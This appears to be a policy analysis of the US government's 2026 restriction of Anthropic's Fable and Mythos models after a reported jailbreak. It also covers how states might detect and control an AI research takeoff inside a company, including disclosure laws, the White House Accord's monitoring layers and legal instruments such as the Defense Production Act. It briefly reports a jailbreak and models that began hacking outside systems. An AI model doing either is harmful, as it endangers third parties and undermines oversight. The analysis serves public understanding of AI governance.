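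Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that officials asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and didn't explain the threat. Both accounts could be largely true, since Anthropic's side says it spent the afternoon arguing that the jailbreak was minor.

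Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic first said the jailbreak had found only a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June it added that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one flaw, but that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government had overreacted. This evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic or people it gave information to.

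Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter to Anthropic (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). But Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who also saw a copy, reported that he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China or Russia would get the models. He seems to have named a legal category of risk without giving evidence for it.

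Officials also worried about who would get Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive it, many of them abroad, and later added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The order also came during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes a political motive plausible. Some officials already wanted the order, and Amazon's report probably determined its timing.

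### Whether using a model is an export

The order depended on the idea that a company exports a model whenever a foreigner uses it. BIS had previously taken the opposite view of cloud software, and Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government might point to distillation, since a user who can distil a model gets some of the technology behind it. The essay calls this argument doubtful, because the same rules let companies share finished programs with foreigners even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from them.

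A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the order. A future order on the same grounds would therefore face serious legal doubts. But Anthropic obeyed this one within hours, so a government may be able to cut off access to a model long before a court decides whether it had that power.

### Who lost access

An order meant to keep a capability away from foreigners also took it away from Americans. For more than two weeks, the best Anthropic model available to American companies was Opus 4.8, which their foreign competitors could also use. The order shrank the country's lead in what its people could use, without changing its lead in what its companies could build.

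Defenders were among those who lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, although the model was meant to help organisations fix flaws before attackers found them. If the government had told Anthropic in advance to build a system for checking nationality, the company might have kept access open for its American users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need such checks.

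No other company received an order like this, although the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos at expert cybersecurity tasks. An official told Axios that other models were still below the level at which the government would act. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. By late June, the government was starting to treat the leading companies more alike, but OpenAI lost a few weeks of sales from a new product, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers were already using.

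Some people concerned about AI safety thought that the order had weakened the wrong company. They hoped that a cautious developer would gain a lead and use it to slow down when AI began to automate research. Anthropic had warned loudly about Mythos's abilities and accepted unpopular safeguards. It then lost revenue, and many of its own researchers could no longer use its best model.

The direct delay was probably small. If Mythos made research 1.5 times as fast as Opus 4.8 did, and every researcher lost it for 18 days, they would still have done the work that takes 12 days with Mythos. That is a loss of six days from a lead that lasted between three and six months. The effect on incentives could be more serious, because a company that expects its warnings to lead to a ban has a reason to give fewer of them. Anthropic does want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, though, under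 a transparent process based on technical facts. It objected to how the government used that power.

### The security case and its critics

The government had a real danger to consider, because Mythos can find unknown software flaws and combine them into complete attacks. A serious jailbreak could give those abilities to anyone with an account, and Bessent feared attacks on the financial system. There was also some reason to think withholding the model would delay the spread of these abilities, because in July British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's cybersecurity abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models.

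The economist Tyler Cowen warned in The Free Press that a move like this could cripple AI progress in the United States and around the world. He disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. The move did no such damage in eighteen days, so his warning applies better to a lasting policy of withdrawing models without notice.

The Stimson Center argues that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while doing little to fix insecure software. It cites an estimate that open-weight models are only six to nine months behind the frontier, and concludes that the government should use that time to improve defences. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but the delay is useful if defenders get the model first, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. The June order had the opposite effect while it lasted.

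### Foreign customers and the cost of data centres

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, made the main economic objection, which Willison (2026) quotes. He argued that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. He added that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to almost the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred government-approved companies. Ball was about to join OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he had an interest in the question, though the order had affected his future employer's main rival.

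A hypothetical model costs $4 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month after running costs, half of it abroad, for the six months it stays at the frontier. The company makes a $2 billion profit. If it can't sell the model abroad, it earns $3 billion and loses $1 billion overall. Losing one month of worldwide sales instead would cut the profit in half. Investors who expected either outcome would pay for fewer chips.

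Restricting access can therefore weaken the advantage in computing power that chip controls are meant to protect. The effect depends on whom the government excludes. Anthropic was already blocking customers in adversary countries, so the sales it lost in June were to Americans and to users in friendly or neutral countries. Blocking only adversaries loses much less revenue, but it does not stop the fraudulent accounts that Chinese developers allegedly used to distil Claude. Checking the identity of every large customer would close some of these accounts without giving up the world market.

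Once AI does most AI research, a developer might gain more by using its chips to build its next model than by renting out the current one, and might stop selling its best model to anyone. Foreign customers would lose access without any government order, but the developer's domestic rivals would lose it too.

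## Judging whether a government would notice a takeoff inside a company

If a developer uses its best model only for internal research, outsiders can't test it, and even the developer's government might not know that a takeoff has begun. The country would be ahead in AI, but only the company's executives could act on that lead.

### Bostrom's argument and the case against it

In 2014 Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects, presumably because almost nobody expected superintelligence soon. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes Bostrom's prediction that if prestigious scientists came to think it was close, the major agencies would probably start to monitor relevant researchers, and governments could promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress.

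Bostrom thought the difficulty of monitoring depended on its purpose. An agency that only wanted to follow the leading project might need to watch just the few projects with the most resources. To stop all unauthorised work, it would also have to find many small groups and individuals. He expected AI projects to be harder to find than projects that need expensive equipment, because AI research required only a personal computer. Frontier developers now need enormous data centres, so by his reasoning an agency should find them easily.

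Carrigan called the passage politically naive because it assumes that technology firms aren't already tied to the national security establishment. Such ties could help officials learn about a project early, but might also make them less willing to interfere with it. Bostrom acknowledged that the authorities might fail to notice. According to Grace's summary, this could happen if firms and academics fought the idea that their research was dangerous.

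Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a stronger reason to doubt that a government would notice in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public saw it, and a delay that long matters more now that AI is advancing faster. If internal models speed up research, a company could build several generations while outsiders are still studying an old one, and governments could fall too far behind to respond.

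METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a related criticism of testing models just before release. That approach suits products such as cars, which mainly endanger their users, but an AI model can do harm before it has any customers, for example if someone steals it.

Bostrom's argument is about finding the leading project, and Apollo's is about knowing how fast it is progressing. American officials can easily find the leading companies, which publicise their plans. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI could begin to develop its own successors sooner than most institutions are prepared for. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* says the company already has an automated "research intern" and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Officials are much less likely to know when research inside one of these companies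 suddenly accelerates.

### Signals from inside and outside the company

| Signal | Who receives it | How often | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and power demand | Chip sellers, cloud companies and utilities, with officials mostly learning second-hand | Continuously for power, quarterly for company accounts | It shows how much computing a company has, but not what the company does with it |
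| Staff reports | Managers, and sometimes regulators or journalists | Irregularly | Managers ignore warnings, and staff fear for their jobs |
| Legally required disclosures | California, the European Commission and, from 2027, New York | Every few months, at set stages of development or after an incident | They cover specific dangers and products, but not the speed of research |
| Tests by government institutes | CAISI in the United States, the AI Security Institute in Britain | Mostly around a model's release | The institute can test only the models it receives |
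| Measures of how much research AI does | The public | When the company chooses | Each company uses its own definitions |

Chips and electricity use are the hardest signals to hide, but a government tracking only these would have missed the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. A company can also move chips from serving customers to doing research without much change in its electricity use. Customers might notice lower usage limits before officials noticed the shift.

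Staff usually know first, but what they know may stay inside the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Business partners can alert the government sooner. In June, Amazon called the White House about Fable 5, and the government restricted the model a day later. But Amazon had found a fault in a released product, and it would have had much less to report about a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

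Government institutes have a better chance of noticing a takeoff if companies give them models early, as Anthropic agreed to do in June. If an institute first tests a model after four months of internal use, its results show how capable the company's models were four months earlier. A test of the model's abilities also doesn't show how much the company's research has sped up.

### Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

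California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring reports on secret progress. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The office is allowed, but not required, to pass this information to the federal government.

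The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that doubles the speed of a company's research doesn't necessarily create a risk of catastrophe, so a company could obey the law without telling California about the acceleration. The law also protects some employees who report dangers to the authorities, mainly those whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices only that research is going unusually fast may not be protected.

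New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, neither state's law lets regulators stop a release or requires companies to substantively reduce risk.

The European Union's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations or the developer learns that it will. This could alert officials to a model before its release. But the rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, and an exemption for purely internal uses may cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

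The US federal government has less legal power than California or the EU to require regular reports from American AI companies. President Biden's 2023 order made companies report their largest training runs, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Bills in Congress to replace it had stalled by spring 2026. The federal government therefore relies largely on voluntary arrangements with the companies.

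### What three companies disclosed in autumn 2026

| Company | Finding | What the company measured |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February | The share of work in which AI takes the lead |
| OpenAI | Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October | The success rate on tasks that staff gave to agents |
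| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up, as of October | The rate at which its AI systems improve |

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's involvement from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached full autonomy.

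The rise from under 1% to 26% may overstate the change. If Claude was already doing much of the work on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them into the "led" category at about the same time. Anthropic also used Claude to judge Claude's contribution.

OpenAI's 46% is an average over very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI's September data also counts some tasks as successes even though a person had to intervene. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, this happened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours.

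A company can score very differently on Anthropic's and OpenAI's measures. Suppose it has 1,000 research tasks of equal size and gives 100 to AI agents, which complete 46. The agents' success rate is 46%, but AI has done only 4.6% of the company's research.

Neither measure shows how much faster the research is going. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole goes faster by a factor of

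1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* at 0.26, the speed-up is at most 1.35, even if the AI works instantly. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is above that limit. The formula leaves out tasks on which Claude only helps and experiments that nobody would have had time to run without it.

Google DeepMind looked at the results of its research instead of AI's part in it, and found that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI could still be doing much of the company's research, because progress might have slowed without it as the remaining problems got harder. An official would therefore have no good reason to use these figures to rank OpenAI first, Anthropic second and Google last.

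Researchers disagree about how to convert staff productivity into overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would require a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. If a company told the government that its researchers had become five times as productive, officials could conclude that progress had doubled or that it had hardly changed, depending on which estimate they used.

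Measures of output would be easier to compare. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post with the same main title as the September one, includes a capability index as well as counts of experiments and lines of code. A government could ask every company for the monthly score of its best internal model on the same set of tests. The monthly scores would also provide the dates needed to adjust publicly measured gaps between companies for unreleased models.

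### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI in general, so the title doesn't imply that anyone has built AI far more capable than people. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

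1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

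On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they have common standards to apply.

The Accord covers models in training, so auditors could see a system long before its release. But their reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers sends them to the government. Officials would learn about a sudden acceleration only if the company or its auditor decided to tell them. The Accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

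Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could enable the government to notice a takeoff inside a company if its members had the right to read the auditors' reports.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes placing evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research that Claude leads. If they published their findings every month, officials would learn more than the Accord guarantees, but only about Anthropic.

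### How much a report can miss

The formula that converts a lead into a ratio of time horizons also works for out-of-date information. If officials' latest information is *a* months old, the company's present horizon is 2^(*a*/*d*) times the horizon they last heard about, where *d* is the doubling time, currently about 3.6 months. The table gives this factor just before the next report arrives, assuming companies report instantly.

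| Reporting interval | *d* = 3.6 months | *d* = 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Three months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Six months | 3.2 | 10 |
| One year | 10 | 102 |

Reports also take time to write. If a company needs a month to prepare each quarterly report, the information in the last one is four months old when the next arrives, and the factor rises from 1.8 to 2.2.

Officials who know the doubling time can extrapolate, so steady growth shouldn't surprise them, but a sudden acceleration could. Suppose the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to 1.8 just after a quarterly report. Officials would expect 1.8-fold growth by the next report, but actual growth would be 3.2-fold. The steep final stage of Bostrom's one-year takeoff lasts three months, so it could fit between two quarterly reports. Requiring companies to notify the government within days of crossing a set level would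 handle this better than a fixed schedule.

Outside assessments can take longer than a quarter to reach the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later, which is slightly longer than AI time horizons take to double at the current pace.

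### How the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union found out about the atomic bomb from spies and from one of its own physicists. By the autumn of 1941 its agents in London had reported on British plans for a bomb, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working in Britain, had begun passing secrets. In 1942 the Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Fuchs later moved to Los Alamos, and in June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

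The Soviet government received the first reports in 1941 but did not properly understand them until 1943 or act on a large scale until 1945. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the reports contained some disinformation. In early 1943 the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who led a small Soviet bomb project, studied them and recognised their value. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The war with Germany, which left few resources for anything else, accounts for much of the delay.

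A government can also know something without telling its own leaders. Harry Truman was vice president for almost three months without knowing what the Manhattan Project was for, and received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. By then Soviet intelligence had been following the project for years.

Unlike Moscow, a host government today can openly question the company's executives and pass laws that require them to answer. Flyorov's clue would be weaker now because AI companies already withhold many of their methods. A better clue would be a company that keeps buying chips but stops releasing models, or cuts back its customers' access without explanation.

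The information is still hard to understand. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the real figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. An official who read only the public version could reasonably have thought that the company was well short of doubling its research speed.

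Even experts with unusual access were unsure. METR's team spent 11 weeks on its assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica, its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A government without its own specialists would struggle to choose between them, even if it received all the evidence.

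Acting can be much quicker, as the US government's order against Anthropic in June showed. A gradual acceleration inside a company is less likely to provoke such a quick response, because there may be no single event alarming enough to make someone call the White House.

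## Bringing a company's lead under state control

A government that notices a takeoff inside a company may want to stop the company's work, use its models, direct its research or own it. Each aim needs different powers, so a state that can stop a company can't necessarily direct it. The order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 worked within hours, but it didn't let officials run those models or decide what Anthropic would build next.

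The table lists the US government's main instruments, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What it can compel | Speed | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Only what the company accepts | Hours to months | The company can refuse |
| Equity stake | Whatever the voting rights allow, which is little for a small stake | Weeks to months | The company must agree, or Congress must pass a law |
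| Licensing | A company must wait or accept conditions | Hours for an export order, years for a new law | No federal law requires a licence to train a model |
| Defense Production Act | Priority service, and perhaps supply on the government's terms | Days | It may not cover products the company doesn't already make |
| Exclusion from government supply | Nothing directly, but the company loses sales | Days | Courts disagree about who counts as a risk |
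| Seizure | Control of the company's property | Hours to announce | It needs a law and compensation |

The ranking is rough. Exclusion can hurt a company more than the Defense Production Act would, but it gives the state no control over what the company makes.

### Contracts and licences

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Such a contract can include conditions that no law imposes, for example on security, but a company that dislikes them can decline the contract.

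The government bargains best when several companies offer similar models. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. If one company were a year ahead of its domestic rivals, the Pentagon would have to accept that company's terms or use a much worse model.

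A licence requirement gives officials bargaining power even when suppliers are scarce. In June Anthropic promised closer cooperation and the government withdrew its order. But that order relied on export law, which covers foreigners' access, so it would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from using the same models to build better ones. Requiring a licence for training or internal use would take a new act of Congress.

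### Public stakes in AI companies

Within a few weeks in summer 2026, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders, the Republican president Donald Trump and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, all proposed public stakes in AI companies. Sanders wanted the government to own 50% of the large ones. Days later, on 5 June, Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By July, Altman was suggesting that each leading company give 5% of its equity to a public fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government ...* (Moon, 2026).

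Altman said he wanted Americans to share in the gains from AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026), host Sebastian Mallaby noted that OpenAI might also want government contracts or Trump's goodwill.

If a company is valued at $1 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $50 billion and a 50% stake is worth $500 billion. The smaller stake would give the public a share of the profits but hardly any say in decisions. Even half the shares might not be enough to control the company, because voting rights aren't always proportional to ownership. Anthropic, for example, has given an independent trust the power to choose most of its directors.

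The US government has experience as a shareholder. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it already owed the company. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts stakes in 40 companies by November 2026 and describes them as bids for control. The terms of the Intel agreement don't fit that description well, because they gave the government no board seat and required it to vote with the board on most matters. But Trump had publicly told Intel's chief executive to resign two weeks before the deal, so his influence didn't depend on the shares.

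A "golden share" gives much more formal control for much less money, because it carries a veto over particular decisions whatever its size. The US government got one in 2025 as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, and can use it to block plant closures and a move of the headquarters. A similar share in an AI company could carry a veto over releasing a model or moving its weights abroad.

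None of the summer's proposals appears to have led to a stake in a frontier developer, and the White House Accord doesn't transfer any shares.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains how its powers might apply to AI:

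- **Priority.** The government's order goes ahead of every other customer's. Agencies do this routinely, and it would let the Pentagon use Claude first if Anthropic ran short of chips.
- **Compelled contracts.** The president can make a capable company accept an order.
- **Allocation.** The president can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions of his choosing. This could plausibly include computing power in data centres. Presidents have barely used it since the Korean War.
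- **Information.** The government can demand reports. President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on this power.

The main legal question is whether the government can demand a product that a company doesn't already sell. If the Pentagon asked for the existing Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was requesting the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such service to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

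An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the order might also violate the First Amendment if training a model counts as expression. An expert quoted by Courthouse News said no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

An order could take effect within days. Disobeying it is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. The threat of an order may be enough to make a company cooperate, since few companies want to fight the president in court over an unclear law.

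The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Act seems to have survived, because CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported in late October that Trump was using it to increase fuel production. Anyone counting on the Act in a takeoff could find that the power they need has lapsed.

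### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout that time, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons and existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do.

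Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026)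 calls it the first ever applied to an American company.

The designation relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Press reports say the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Yet on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

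Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The table compares the California ruling with the appeals court's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's ruling.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
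| Who can be a risk | An adversary who might sabotage a system | Any person who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None after it delivers a model | It continues, because Anthropic trains every new version |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, 2–1 |

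The appeals court said it did not dispute the California court's reading of the narrower 2010 law. The courts disagreed mainly about the government's motive, reaching opposite conclusions from largely the same events. The California court also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law covered only deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right about that risk, the ruling gives the government power over the whole American AI industry, because one example may be enough to make the other companies comply.

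Joel Thayer defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, which both sides agreed the Pentagon could do, but it doesn't explain why other agencies and unrelated contractors also had to stop dealing with Anthropic.

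On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

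The Pentagon originally wanted Claude without the two restrictions, and excluding Anthropic did not achieve that. Excluding a company is practical for a government only while that company's domestic rivals are close behind, and it became awkward once Anthropic had Mythos, for which the government had no easy substitute. In April, a month after the designation, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos.

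### Seizure and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 on 2 June, 55 days after the order. The majority held that the president had no power to take the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

The standard test comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. Truman's case fell into the last group because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

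A president who seized an AI company today would have even less statutory support than Truman had when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. Congress could pass a new law, possibly within days in an emergency. A president could also seize the company first and hope to finish before the courts acted. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after his seizure, and a delay of that length would matter in a takeoff lasting a few months.

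The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for property it takes, normally at market value. A company worth $1 trillion would cost about five times the $200 billion that Congress spends on research and development each year. The price would probably be highest during a takeoff, when investors could see what the company had built. Buying only the model weights or the right to use them might cost less, but nobody has established how a court would value them.

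### How the Chinese state controls AI companies

The Chinese government has most of the same instruments, and its courts rarely stop it from using them. It also has several that the US government lacks:

- **Small shares with large rights.** In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board.
- **Approval before release.** Developers must register public chatbots with the internet regulator, which checks how they answer political questions.
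- **A duty to help.** The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence agencies.
- **Control over people, money and equipment.** Examples are the travel curbs on AI researchers, the blocked sale of Manus and the limits on American capital and chips.

These powers let Beijing intervene in a company without owning it. City governments own shares in some developers, and in March 2025 funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu. But the cities were competing to attract a promising company, so their investments are weak evidence of central control.

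Using these powers can harm the technology industry. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares days before its planned listing. They then imposed new rules and fines on much of the industry, and investors lost confidence. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Ant's founder Jack Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, to reassure them. The Chinese state can take over a company faster than the US government can, but it has the same reasons to worry about what happens to the company afterwards.

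### Whether control secures the lead

A state that takes control of the leading company may not keep the company's lead, which depends partly on people who can resign. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. The board reinstated him within five days. Employees of a seized company could also threaten to leave, and California's ban on non-compete agreements would let them join a rival immediately. Many are foreign citizens who might lose their jobs if the state required security clearances.

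Suppose the company's research slows to a fraction *v* of its rivals' pace. A lead of *L* months then disappears after

*t* = *L* / (1 − *v*)

months. A two-month lead over domestic rivals would last eight months if research slowed to three quarters of the rivals' pace, and four months if it slowed to half. The national lead is safer. If the seized company collapsed and its staff joined other American companies, the United States would still be two to seven months ahead of China, on the figures for 2026. A takeover would put the national lead at risk mainly if it frightened researchers into leaving the country or investors into abandoning the whole industry.

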